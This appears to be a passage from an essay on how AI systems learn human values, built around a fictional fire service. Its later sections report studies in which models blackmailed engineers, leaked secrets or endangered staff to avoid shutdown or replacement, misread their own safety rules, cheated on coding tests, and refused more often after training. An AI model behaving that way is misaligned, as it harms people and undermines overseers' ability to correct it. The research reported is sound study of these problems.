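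Greene and Railton are probably each right about different cases. Experience of ordinary deception prepares people well for the fraudster who imitates the grandson's voice, because trust and betrayal work much as they always have, but it doesn't prepare them for the effects of ten million identical conversations. Railton's account also depends on feedback. The lawyer finds out whether she won, but someone with a strong feeling about whether future people's lives count as much as present ones will never find out whether that feeling was right.

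Another objection is that moral reasoning can't replace intuition, because it needs intuitions to start from. Selim Berker made a version of this objection in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009). An experiment can show that people respond to physical force, but it can't show that physical force is morally irrelevant. To reach that conclusion, Greene has to rely on a judgment that seems right to him and to his readers. Greene accepts that science can't settle moral questions without some moral assumptions, but he thinks the ones he needs are modest.

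The cryonics facility shows how much an analysis can depend on its inputs. Suppose it holds 200 frozen bodies, and a crew of four would each face a 1% chance of death in saving them. The expected loss is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 lives. If each body has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revival, the expected gain is 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 lives, and the commander should send the crew in. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected gain is only 0.002 lives, and the crew should stay out. The break-even chance is 1 in 5,000, and nobody knows whether the real chance is higher or lower. The calculation also rests on two assumptions that arithmetic can't justify: that reviving a frozen person is worth as much as saving a living one, and that a commander may trade a firefighter's life for a chance of revival.

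People check moral reasoning against their intuitions about particular cases and revise whichever seems less secure. The philosopher John Rawls called the result *reflective equilibrium*. This process resembles the middle of Hammond's continuum, and it can catch some mistakes. An engineer whose formula gives a road a negative number of accidents knows that the formula is wrong, but someone whose moral argument reaches a shocking conclusion can't be as sure. The argument may contain a mistake, or the shock may be a prejudice, like that of the many people who once found the idea of votes for women absurd.

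### Whose judgments to record, and in which mode

For ordinary house fires, the fire service could reasonably record the quick orders of its most successful commanders. Asking them to reflect at length on every fire would probably add little, just as reflection added little in simple diagnoses. Recording many orders for similar fires would help more, because the AI could then average out the commanders' inconsistency, as Goldberg's formulas did for the clinicians.

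A structural engineer is probably the best person to record for the damaged skyscraper. The record should contain the calculation and the facts that went into it, since the engineer's gut feeling about the building may be no better than a commander's. A second engineer should check the calculation, and the developer should test the method on fires with known outcomes before the AI applies it widely. The commander's judgment is still useful for deciding whether a crew could carry out the plan.

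Long reasoning is a poor substitute for relevant knowledge. The medical students' reflections did not improve on their first impressions, but when written down they might have looked more thorough than an experienced doctor's one-line diagnosis. A developer who chose demonstrations by the length of their reasoning could end up choosing the students' over the doctor's.

Recording a person's first answer as well as the final one would also help. Moxley's stronger players abandoned their first move in 78% of difficult positions and only 27% of easy ones, so a change of mind was a useful sign of difficulty. Recording only final answers loses that information. Similarly, if raters have only a few seconds to compare two answers, the developer is collecting intuitions, even if the instructions ask for careful thought.

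Moral judgments need both intuition and analysis, from people with different kinds of knowledge. A nurse who has given bad news hundreds of times may have a better sense of how to do it than any theory could provide. Someone who understands banking can explain what happens when ten million people get the same advice. Where intuition and analysis still disagree, the developer should keep both answers and label how each was reached. At the cryonics facility, one commander might send the crew in after calculating the likely outcomes, and another might hold them back because it feels wrong to risk living people for frozen ones. Without those labels, an AI trained on both orders would learn only that commanders sometimes send the crew in and sometimes don't.

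## Inferring what people value instead of copying what they do

According to premise 1, an AI learns from demonstrations and feedback how people judged the cases they encountered. But it might also find the rule behind someone's judgments and apply it more reliably than the person does. It might even work out what the person was trying to achieve and find a better way to achieve it.

### Formulas that outdo the people they imitate

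A simple imitation of a person's judgment can be more accurate than the person. Goldberg found this in *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), which studied 29 clinicians who had judged 861 psychiatric patients from 11 personality-test scores. For each clinician, he made a formula that weighted the scores to predict that clinician's judgments, without using the patients' real diagnoses.

When Goldberg fitted the formulas to all the patients, 86% of the formulas matched the real diagnoses better than the clinicians they imitated. When he fitted them to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% still did. But the typical gain was small. In this table, a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement with the diagnoses, and 0 means no relation to them.

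| Source of the judgments | Correlation with the real diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Typical formula imitating one clinician | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians' ratings | 0.35 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Most accurate formula imitating one clinician | 0.43 |
| Formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |

Averaging the clinicians' ratings removes much of their inconsistency, as the formulas do, and it helped more than imitating one clinician did. Fitting a formula to the average brought no further gain. Cronbach and Gleser, two other psychologists whom Goldberg quotes, warned that imitating several judges at once doesn't remove a misconception the judges share.

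### The lens model equation

Psychologists use the *lens model equation* to separate the reasons a judge is accurate or inaccurate. It compares a formula that predicts the judge's answers from a set of cues with one that predicts the real outcomes from the same cues.

accuracy = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

- *Match* (G) is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if the judge gives the cues roughly the weights they deserve.
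- *Predictability* (R_e) is how well the best formula predicts the outcomes. It puts a number on what Kahneman and Klein call validity.
- *Consistency* (R_s) is how closely the judge's answers follow the judge's own formula.
- The *residual* (C) is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge has noticed something useful that the formulas miss, such as a telling combination of cues.

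For Goldberg's typical clinician, the first part of the equation is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77, or about 0.24, and the second part adds about 0.05. A formula imitating the clinician is perfectly consistent, so its accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or about 0.31. It gains about 0.07 from consistency and loses the 0.05 that came from whatever the clinician noticed that the formula leaves out.

Suppose we ignore the residual, and a fire commander's match is 0.9, predictability is 0.7 and consistency is 0.75. The commander's accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.75, or about 0.47. An AI that applied the commander's rule with perfect consistency would reach 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

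Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered almost 320,000 judgments from 259 tasks. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55. Formulas imitating them would have averaged 0.64, although this figure was calculated from an equation, not measured on new cases. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, looked only at tasks resembling real decisions and found that formulas beat the judges in 42 of 52. The average gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, though they did not consider this clear evidence that expertise matters.

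Experts may gain less because they use combinations of cues that a weighted sum can't represent. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, the residual averaged 0.17 in tasks with expert judges and 0.03 in tasks with novices. A neural network can represent these combinations, so it should lose less of an expert's skill than Goldberg's formulas did.

Consistency helps only when the match is positive. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests could. A few of the signs they used were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Suppose an AI learned its rule from doctors who treat adults, and enough signs were reversed in newborns to make the match −0.5. With predictability of 0.7, a doctor with a consistency of 0.75 would score −0.5 × 0.7 × 0.75, or about −0.26. The perfectly consistent AI would score −0.35. Both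 would do worse than random guessing, and the AI would do worse than the doctor because it would apply the wrong rule every time.

These formulas are therefore weak evidence against premise 1. They produce a more consistent version of people's judgments, which improves results in familiar cases but can worsen them when the cues change meaning.

### Learners that know more than their teachers

A large language model can also outdo its teachers because it already has knowledge from pretraining. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model to represent people supervising an AI more capable than themselves.

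1. The researchers trained the small model on correct answers to a task.
2. The small model labelled new examples, making some mistakes.
3. The researchers trained a larger model on those labels.
4. They compared it with an identical large model trained on correct answers.

They measured how much of the gap the third step closed between the small model and the fully trained large one. For example, if the small model scores 60%, the large model with the weak teacher 70% and the fully trained large model 80%, the weak teaching has closed half the gap.

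The large models usually did better than their teachers. On language tasks, GPT-4 with a teacher about as capable as GPT-2 reached a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, once the researchers encouraged it to keep its own confident answers when they disagreed with the teacher's labels. It closed much less of the gap between its teacher's performance and its own full ability when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Large models could also learn to copy their teachers' mistakes.

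Researchers can sometimes train a model without a teacher's labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a model search for labels that were logically consistent and that it could predict from one another. On tests of mathematics, truthfulness and helpfulness, training on these labels worked about as well as training on correct ones. But the method failed on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, because the model had no existing knowledge from which to infer it.

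These experiments are better evidence against premise 1 than Goldberg's formulas are. The labels seem to work partly by indicating which of the model's existing concepts the task is about. A fire AI that already understood steel and human injury might learn from ordinary fires that commanders want their crews to survive, and then apply that aim in a building no commander understood. But all these tests had answers that somebody could check, so they don't show that a model can answer a question people haven't settled, such as how much risk to take for frozen bodies.

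### Working back from orders to goals

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour, commonly works like this:

1. The AI proposes a *reward function*, a rule that scores actions or their results.
2. It uses a model of how fires develop to calculate how good each possible order would have been by that rule.
3. It assumes that a commander's chance of choosing an order rises with the order's value, just as a reward model assumes that raters tend to choose the output with the higher score.
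4. It adjusts the reward function to make the recorded orders as likely as possible.

Once the AI has a reward function, it can combine that function with a better model of fires than the commander had. But there are usually many reward functions that fit the same behaviour.

Some of the differences between them are harmless. Doubling every score leaves the best plan unchanged. So does *shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) analysed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Shaping starts with any function Φ that assigns a number to each situation. Whenever an action leads from situation s to situation s′, it adds this amount to the reward:

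F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which determines how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Suppose γ = 1, so rewards count the same whenever they come. Let Φ be 2 while a crew is inside a building and 0 when it is outside or the incident is over. The new reward adds 2 points when the crew goes in and subtracts 2 when it comes out or the incident ends. These changes cancel over the whole incident, so every plan keeps its original total. An AI that learned the new reward might still seem to think that commanders like sending crews into buildings and dislike bringing them out.

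Ng and his colleagues proved that shaping never changes which plan is best. They also proved that, apart from rescaling, no other change to the reward is guaranteed to keep the same plan best unless we know more about how the world responds to actions. This matters for new situations because two rewards can lead to the same orders in every building a fire service has recorded but to different orders elsewhere.

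### Two rewards that agree until the skyscraper

Suppose a commander has to decide whether a crew should continue searching an upper floor. Both of these rewards give 10 points for continuing the search and 0 for withdrawing:

- The *crew-safety reward* subtracts 100 points multiplied by the chance that the floor will collapse under the crew.
- The *sagging-floor reward* subtracts 50 points if the floor is visibly sagging.

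| Situation | Chance of collapse | Crew-safety reward for staying | Sagging-floor reward for staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded fires, firm floor | 1% | 10 − 1 = 9, so stay | 10, so stay |
| Recorded fires, sagging floor | 60% | 10 − 60 = −50, so withdraw | 10 − 50 = −40, so withdraw |
| Damaged skyscraper, firm floor | 40% | 10 − 40 = −30, so withdraw | 10, so stay |

The two rewards give the same results for every recorded fire because sagging and danger always occurred together. They differ in the skyscraper, where the steel has lost its shielding and the floor may collapse without sagging first. More records of ordinary fires would not help the AI choose between them.

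One well-chosen record might distinguish a reward for crew safety from a reward for avoiding sagging floors. Suppose a crew once searched an old timber house whose floors had sagged harmlessly for a century, and the commander, who knew this, let them continue. Only the crew-safety reward fits that order. Developers can therefore settle some questions about unfamiliar buildings by looking for familiar cases in which two explanations predict different orders, without needing a demonstration from the skyscraper.

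The AI also needs to estimate the 40% chance of collapse accurately. If it learned to estimate danger only from commanders, it would probably think a firm floor had a 1% chance of collapsing, and it would keep the crew inside even with the right reward. It has to use engineering to predict collapses, while still learning its values from the commanders.

An AI can learn the wrong goal even when the training reward is correct. In *goal misgeneralisation*, it keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. The CoinRun programs that ran past the coin are one example. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes another, from a maze game with keys and locked chests. The program earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. In training there were more chests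 than keys, so it was always worth collecting another key. In test mazes with more keys than chests, the program kept collecting keys it could never use, often before opening the remaining chests.

The program had learned to treat a means as the goal. Its training reward didn't distinguish between the two, because keys were scarce in every maze.

### Telling values from mistakes

So far, we have assumed that the commanders choose good orders most of the time. But people make mistakes, often the same ones repeatedly. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a task in which children point to one of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, knowing that they will get the other tray. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five treats and so get only two. An AI that took their choices at face value would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

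Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how deep this problem goes. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a *planner*, which is whatever turns the person's goals into actions, including all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions. At least four combinations would produce exactly the same orders from a fire commander:

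- The commander wants to save lives and is good at it, with some human weaknesses.
- The commander wants nothing and gives these orders regardless.
- The commander's only wish is to give exactly these orders, and the commander always succeeds.
- The commander wants people to die but plans so badly that the orders mostly save them.

More observation can't distinguish between the four combinations. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and all four still fit. If an AI has no information about the planner, then whatever it does, there is some possible reward function by which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible.

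Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, does not help here. The second and third explanations are about as simple as any that could fit, because they contain little beyond a list of what the commander does. The fourth is about as simple as the first, since it is the first with both the goal and the planner reversed. Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any reasonable way of measuring simplicity. They also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the second and third because it has to include many details about human biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

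People still infer one another's wishes all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions, such as what counts as a mistake, that they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and think developers will have to build some in. With a few modest ones, an AI might learn the rest from data.

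The discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?* shows how hard it is to choose assumptions about people's mistakes. Shah pointed out that an AI can do better than people only if it has a good model of their mistakes. Dai had suggested that an AI could first learn how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, and then learn those values from the lives they go on to lead. Shah noted that this treats everything people do as a possible mistake, except what they say about how they want their lives to go. Dai replied that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go, too.

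For most fires, the necessary assumptions are uncontroversial, such as that commanders don't want their crews to die. A language model has also been trained on many accounts in which people explain one another's behaviour, so it is unlikely to propose the fourth explanation. It still has to assume that these accounts are a good guide, and they conflict in the cases that matter most. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgments about what is rational vary between cultures, and that people's assessments of their own values depend on the order of the questions. If a commander refuses to risk a crew for frozen bodies, one observer may see a considered priority and another a prejudice against cryonics, and the refusal is consistent with both.

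### Inferring values from other values

People never act on most of what they care about, because most of the relevant situations never arise. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that he has never had to run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, although he would certainly rather not have one there. He is equally confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would not want one in the bedroom either. The cousin presumably wants to stay healthy and uninjured, and a scorpion would threaten that.

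De Font-Reaulx argues that an AI could make the same kind of inference. People value many things as a means to something else, so an AI that knows someone's more basic values and beliefs can calculate how they would value something new. His formula for the value of an outcome o is:

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over the outcomes x that o affects

Here r(o) is the value o has in itself. *Impact* is the difference o makes to the expected value of some other outcome x:

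Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | ¬o)]

P(x | o) is the probability the person assigns to x happening if o happens, and ¬ means "not". The formula simplifies to the difference in value between x and not-x, multiplied by how much o changes the probability of x.

His main example is a woman, Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. Suppose that flu is worth −100 points to her and avoiding it is worth 0. She thinks her risk of flu is 20% without the vaccine and 8% with it. The impact of the vaccine is then (−100 − 0) × (0.08 − 0.20) = 12. If a sore arm is worth −2 points to her, being vaccinated is worth 12 − 2 = 10, and she will get the injection. If she were already immune, the vaccine's impact would be 0 and its value would be −2.

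An AI can also do this calculation in reverse, inferring Miriam's values from her choices. If she chooses the vaccine, an AI that knows her beliefs and how much she dislikes sore arms can infer that avoiding flu is worth more than 2 ÷ 0.12, or about 17 points, to her. It can then predict how much she would value something she has never heard of. If the AI had learned from her other choices that flu is worth −100 points to her, it could predict that a new air filter that lowers her risk from 20% to 15% would be worth about 5 points to her, before subtracting its cost.

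An AI that explained Miriam's behaviour more simply might conclude that she enjoys being vaccinated. It would correctly predict that she would return for next year's vaccine, but it might also offer her injections she doesn't need. The maze program made the same mistake with the keys.

If people who get vaccinated also wash their hands more, their flu rates will make the vaccine look more effective than it is. De Font-Reaulx therefore says that a full version should use the probability that Miriam would get flu if someone vaccinated her and changed nothing else. The sum should also count each harm only once. If flu is worth −100 partly because Miriam would miss work, the AI shouldn't add the missed work again.

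Sotala made a related point about the reasons behind people's preferences. American law once held that landowners controlled the space above their land to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes were invented, this rule would have made every long flight a series of trespasses. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that the new rule seemed right because it took little from landowners and made air travel possible. To work this out, an AI would have had to learn what people wanted from owning land, not just that they preferred the old rule.

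An AI can also extend values to new cases by judging how similar they are to familiar ones. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) had simulated agents choose repeatedly between described actions and receive scores based on people's value judgments. The agents varied in how closely their sense of which actions were alike matched people's. Those with a closer match chose fewer harmful actions while learning and judged unfamiliar actions better.

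Their theory suggests why. Suppose an agent has learned that two kinds of theft both score −3. If the similarity is 0.5 between the two thefts and 0.6 between each theft and a new action, their formula gives the new action a score of 0.6 × (−3 − 3) ÷ (1 + 0.5) = −2.4. If the agent judged the new action's similarity to each theft to be only 0.1, the score would be −0.4, close to neutral.

Judging a new case by its similarity to familiar ones should work well for the fraudster who imitates a grandson's voice, because this fraud closely resembles older ones. It fails for an AI that advises ten million people to move their savings, because each conversation resembles harmless advice from a friend. De Font-Reaulx's method would do better in the second case, provided that the AI can predict the bank's collapse. People have often shown that they don't want to lose their savings, even though they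 have never had to show how they feel about ten million identical conversations.

This is the best reason to reject premise 1 as a general claim. An AI that learned people's basic values from ordinary cases could apply them to extraordinary ones, using facts that the people who taught it never knew. But De Font-Reaulx does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the formula still fits Miriam's behaviour if the AI reverses all her basic values and assumes that she always plans against her own interests. He assumes that people mostly act sensibly on what they want and believe, which is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann think developers need.

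### When values conflict or beliefs are false

The formula requires a single scale for everything a person cares about. Suppose Miriam is a strict vegetarian who learns that the vaccine is grown in eggs. If her objection counts for 4 points, the vaccine is still worth 10 − 4 = 6 to her. If it counts for 15, the vaccine is worth −5, and she will refuse it. To infer the right figure, the AI would need to have seen her weigh her health against her vegetarianism, perhaps when deciding whether to take a medicine that came in gelatine capsules. Her dislike of flu and her habit of ordering vegetable curry don't show how she would choose between the two.

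For the cryonics facility, there may be no such choice to learn from. An AI could learn from other fires how much risk commanders will accept to save living people, but the formula also needs a basic value for the possible revival of a frozen person. De Font-Reaulx defines a person's value for an outcome as how they *would* judge it if they encountered it, so in principle the number exists even if nobody has thought about it. But the same commander might give one number after first hearing the bodies described as patients and another after hearing them described as remains, and the formula doesn't determine which number to use.

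Basic values can also change. Sotala proposes that people come to value some things for their own sake because those things accompanied rewards in the past. A commander may have begun searching every room because it saved lives, and after thirty years may feel that leaving a room unsearched is wrong in itself. If new heat sensors could prove that a room was empty, an AI that treated the search only as a way to save lives would cancel it. The commander might object, and it would be unclear whether the objection reflected a value to respect or a habit to drop.

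False beliefs cause problems both in learning values and in acting on them. Suppose Miriam thinks that the vaccine raises her risk of flu from 20% to 25%. Its value to her is then −5 − 2 = −7, so she refuses it. An AI that assumed she knew the true figures would infer that avoiding flu was worth less than 17 points to her, when in fact she refused because she wants to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx gives the simpler case of Ben, who picks up a can of anchovies. He may want anchovies, or he may think the can contains tuna. An AI that already knows he hates anchovies can guess that he has made a mistake, but it must first have learned of his dislike from behaviour it interpreted correctly.

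An AI that knows someone's beliefs are false still has to decide what to do about them. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help a person smoke if they value smoking only because they think it hardly affects their health. Suppose smoking is worth 5 points in pleasure, serious illness is worth −100, and the smoker thinks smoking raises the risk of illness by one percentage point. Smoking is then worth 5 − 1 = 4 to them. If it really raises the risk by 20 points, it is worth 5 − 20 = −15 by the same basic values. He leaves open which figure the AI should use.

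The choice is easier at the damaged skyscraper. A commander who thinks the floor has a 1% chance of collapse values keeping the crew inside at 9 points, but with an engineer's estimate of 40%, the value is −30. Few commanders would want the AI to use the 1% figure once they knew about the steel, because they gave the order only to save people. The smoker, however, is making a choice about their own life and may want to keep making it even when it is a bad one, so telling them the truth about the risk may be better than acting on −15 without asking.

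To make any of these corrections, an AI has to know what the person believed at the time, which the imaginary fire service's records don't show. If one commander pulled a crew out of a building where most others would have continued, the AI would have to guess whether the commander cared more about the crew or thought the floor was weaker.

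## Teaching an AI the reasons behind the examples

The fire service could fill many of the gaps in its records if commanders wrote a reason beside each order. For example, a commander could write "Withdraw, because this floor may collapse and drop the crew into the fire" instead of just "withdraw". In the damaged skyscraper, an AI that had learned this reason could act on an engineer's warning about the steel without waiting for the floor to sag.

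Premise 1 covers only demonstrations and feedback, so a developer may be able to avoid its limitation by also teaching reasons. Anthropic hoped this would work when it included reasons in Claude's constitution, and during 2026 several research teams tested whether reasons generalize further than examples.

### Refusing a temptation, with and without an explanation

Anthropic began its tests because models from several developers, including its own Claude 4 models, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute Claude's behaviour mainly to a gap in its training. Nearly all its safety training had consisted of conversations, but in the scenarios the model was working alone with tools such as email. They think the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, which included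 science fiction about badly behaved AIs. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

The researchers measured how often Sonnet 4 resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime when tempted. They then trained copies of the model on different material and measured again. The amounts of training material are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

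| Training material | Amount | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Refusals of similar temptations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More refusals with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The plain refusals came from about 10,000 model-written scenarios built like the tests. A second model checked that the assistant resisted the temptation in each response. To get refusals with reasoning, the researchers instructed the assistant to do things like admit uncertainty and work openly within established rules. They deleted these instructions before training the new model on the responses.

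The assistant behaved well in both sets, but the plain refusals often didn't mention the temptation. One of these began with an urgent inspection of a fishing boat's propeller. In a response written under the extra instructions, the assistant faced an unfair performance measure, reasoned that changing the data would be falsifying records, and decided to object through the proper channels.

A refusal that never mentions the temptation is consistent with many lessons, including that propellers are urgent. For the same reason, it was impossible to tell a concern for crews from a dislike of sagging floors. Stating the reason for a refusal rules out many of the wrong lessons.

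The researchers also tried choosing examples with the reward model Anthropic was using to learn from human feedback. These examples worked even worse than the plain refusals. The researchers think the reward model's scores were a poor guide to how an AI should behave in this setting. The three-premise argument gives reason to expect this when a model of past ratings scores an unfamiliar type of case.

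### Advice on other people's dilemmas

The advice in the last row of the table is very different from the tests. In each example, a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight asks the AI what to do. The AI has no tools and faces no temptation of its own. Yet training on 3 million tokens of this advice improved test results as much as training on about 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test.

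The advice also seems to have had wider effects, since the model trained on it did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near-copies of the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training on something close to a test can therefore improve the result without removing the problem the test was meant to detect.

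Claude wrote the advice itself, in roughly these steps:

1. The researchers split Anthropic's constitution into sections.
2. Claude invented a user with a difficult problem related to a section, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content, and then improved the wording of the request.
3. Claude answered under an instruction to follow the constitution.
4. Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

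Leaving out the improvements to the requests made little difference, with misconduct at 2%. Leaving out the final rewrite raised misconduct to 19%, almost as high as with no added training.

This result complicates the claim about reasons. The answers from step 3 were also advice about ethical dilemmas and presumably gave some reasons, but the model learned very little from them. It seems to matter which reasons an answer gives and how carefully it applies them. The rewrite may have improved the answers in other ways, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reasons.

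Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories describe the characters' thoughts as well as their actions, and many are about ordinary difficult conversations. In a separate experiment, training on a large set of these documents and stories lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

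One odd result suggests that a model can learn a set of values without fully adopting them. After this training, models answered "what does Claude think" differently from "what do you think". The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

### Two explanations for the same taste in cheese

The clearest evidence that explanations affect what an AI learns from examples comes from an experiment about cheese in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). The paper adds a stage between pretraining and the usual training on demonstrations, in which the model is trained on many AI-written documents that discuss its model spec and the reasons behind it.

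Two copies of a small language model were trained on the same conversations, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Before this training, one copy had been given documents that explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other had been given documents that explained them by a liking for American things.

The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, which the conversations never mentioned. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies that read the documents but saw no cheese conversations showed these preferences less strongly, so the conversations also strengthened them.

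A fire service could use the same method to separate the crew-safety reward from the sagging-floor reward. It would give the AI a manual explaining that commanders withdraw crews to keep them alive.

The experiment also shows a danger, because the documents about America worked even though nothing in the cheese conversations made their explanation the right one. An AI could just as easily learn a false account of why commanders act as they do, and commanders can't always give a true one. The officer who left the burning house just before its floor collapsed, for example, credited a sixth sense.

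Li and colleagues then tested a more serious case, in which a model working as a company's email agent learns that the company may replace it and could prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The documents for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why "the end justifies the means" is a poor guide for a model with limited knowledge. They also drew on Buddhist ideas about accepting impermanence. The demonstrations were simple conversations in which the model answered a single message.

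| Model | Misconduct before | After demonstrations that include reasoning | After spec documents and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Demonstrations alone, without the documents, accounted for most of the drop in Qwen3's misconduct. The advantage of the documents also shrank as the researchers increased the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. With enough demonstrations, Qwen3 came close to zero misconduct whether or not it had read the documents. The test was then too easy to show any remaining difference, and Li and colleagues warn that training on the documents might add little for developers who do a lot of later training.

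This convergence is weaker evidence against teaching reasons than it may seem, because the demonstrations that caught up included written reasoning, so both methods supplied reasons. It suggests that a developer with plenty of reasoned examples may not need a separate document. A developer with few examples has more to gain from one. The documents let Qwen3 do as well with a tenth as many demonstrations when those included reasoning, and with about a sixtieth as many when they didn't.

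### Explained rules or more rules

Developers who write a constitution or model spec have to decide how much of it should be rules and how much should be explanations. Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first gave only the rules. The second also explained the values behind each rule. The third was as long as the second, but it divided each rule into many narrower ones instead of explaining the values.

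Both longer specs led to less misconduct than the bare rules. Their effects differed more clearly on what Li and colleagues call *policy misuse*, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify something harmful.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with more specific rules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

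A fire manual might include the rule "never abandon a search while people may be alive inside". An AI following that rule could keep a crew in a building that was about to collapse. The author could add a rule about failing floors, but it would help only if the danger came from a floor. An explanation that searches exist to save lives, including the crew's, would also cover a failing roof or a leaking gas main.

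These results come from one family of models and one type of temptation. Adding specific rules still helped, so a developer has no reason to leave out a good rule about damaged shielding just because the manual also explains how heat weakens steel.

In a related method, described in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained five models to follow whatever principles a user supplies, rather than a fixed set. Each model writes a draft, criticises it against each principle and revises it if necessary. In training, it saw between 8 and 15 principles at a time, drawn from a pool of 125 that researchers had gathered from people. A judge model rewarded revisions that improved on the draft.

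Bell and colleagues then tested the models on principles they had not seen. The judge preferred their answers in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with a model that only had the principles in its instructions, and in 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons with a model told to criticise and revise its work but not trained to do so. The trained models also did better with standards of professional ethics from medicine and finance, two fields absent from the training.

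With this method, a fire service that discovered a new hazard could give the AI a principle about it the next day without retraining, but someone would have to discover the hazard first. Most of the unseen principles were probably not very different from the training principles, since both came from the same pool, which included requests for friendly answers and for language suited to the reader's age. Bell and colleagues left out a third field, law, because they had trouble confirming that the judge model's verdicts were reliable there.

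### Rewarding good behaviour without explaining it

OpenAI has had similar success with rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues chose fifteen traits they wanted a model to have, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A language model then wrote realistic conversations in twelve fields to test these traits, along with criteria for judging each answer.

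In one conversation, a director wants the lights on a warehouse's 620 robots to look brighter before important visitors arrive in 50 minutes. Changing the lights requires updating the robots' software, and most of the robots are busy. The criteria reward an answer that looks for a way to avoid the update, or that limits it to a few idle robots and includes a way to undo it if anything goes wrong.

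These conversations made up 5% of the model's training in this stage. The researchers compared it with a model that had the same amount of training but none of these conversations. The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 of 53 other tests, which covered things like deception, cheating on coding tasks and medical advice. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. The model did significantly worse on three tests.

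The researchers also restricted the added conversations to health. The resulting model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. One of these tests sets an impossible coding task that the model can pass only by cheating, and its score for honest behaviour there rose from 0.136 to 0.400. When the researchers kept the full range of conversations but rewarded ordinary helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on any of the ten tests they checked.

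So a model can apply good behaviour learned in one field to another without reading an explanation of it, which counts against any claim that reasons are necessary. The written criteria did supply a standard, but the model received only the resulting scores. The control experiment also suggests that the standard matters more than the situations, consistent with what Kutasov and colleagues found when they left out the final rewrite.

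The trained model was also more cautious. It refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the other model, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. Refusing more can't explain the whole gain, because the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused. But a fire AI can't rely on refusal to keep people safe, because declining to give an order during a fire also has consequences.

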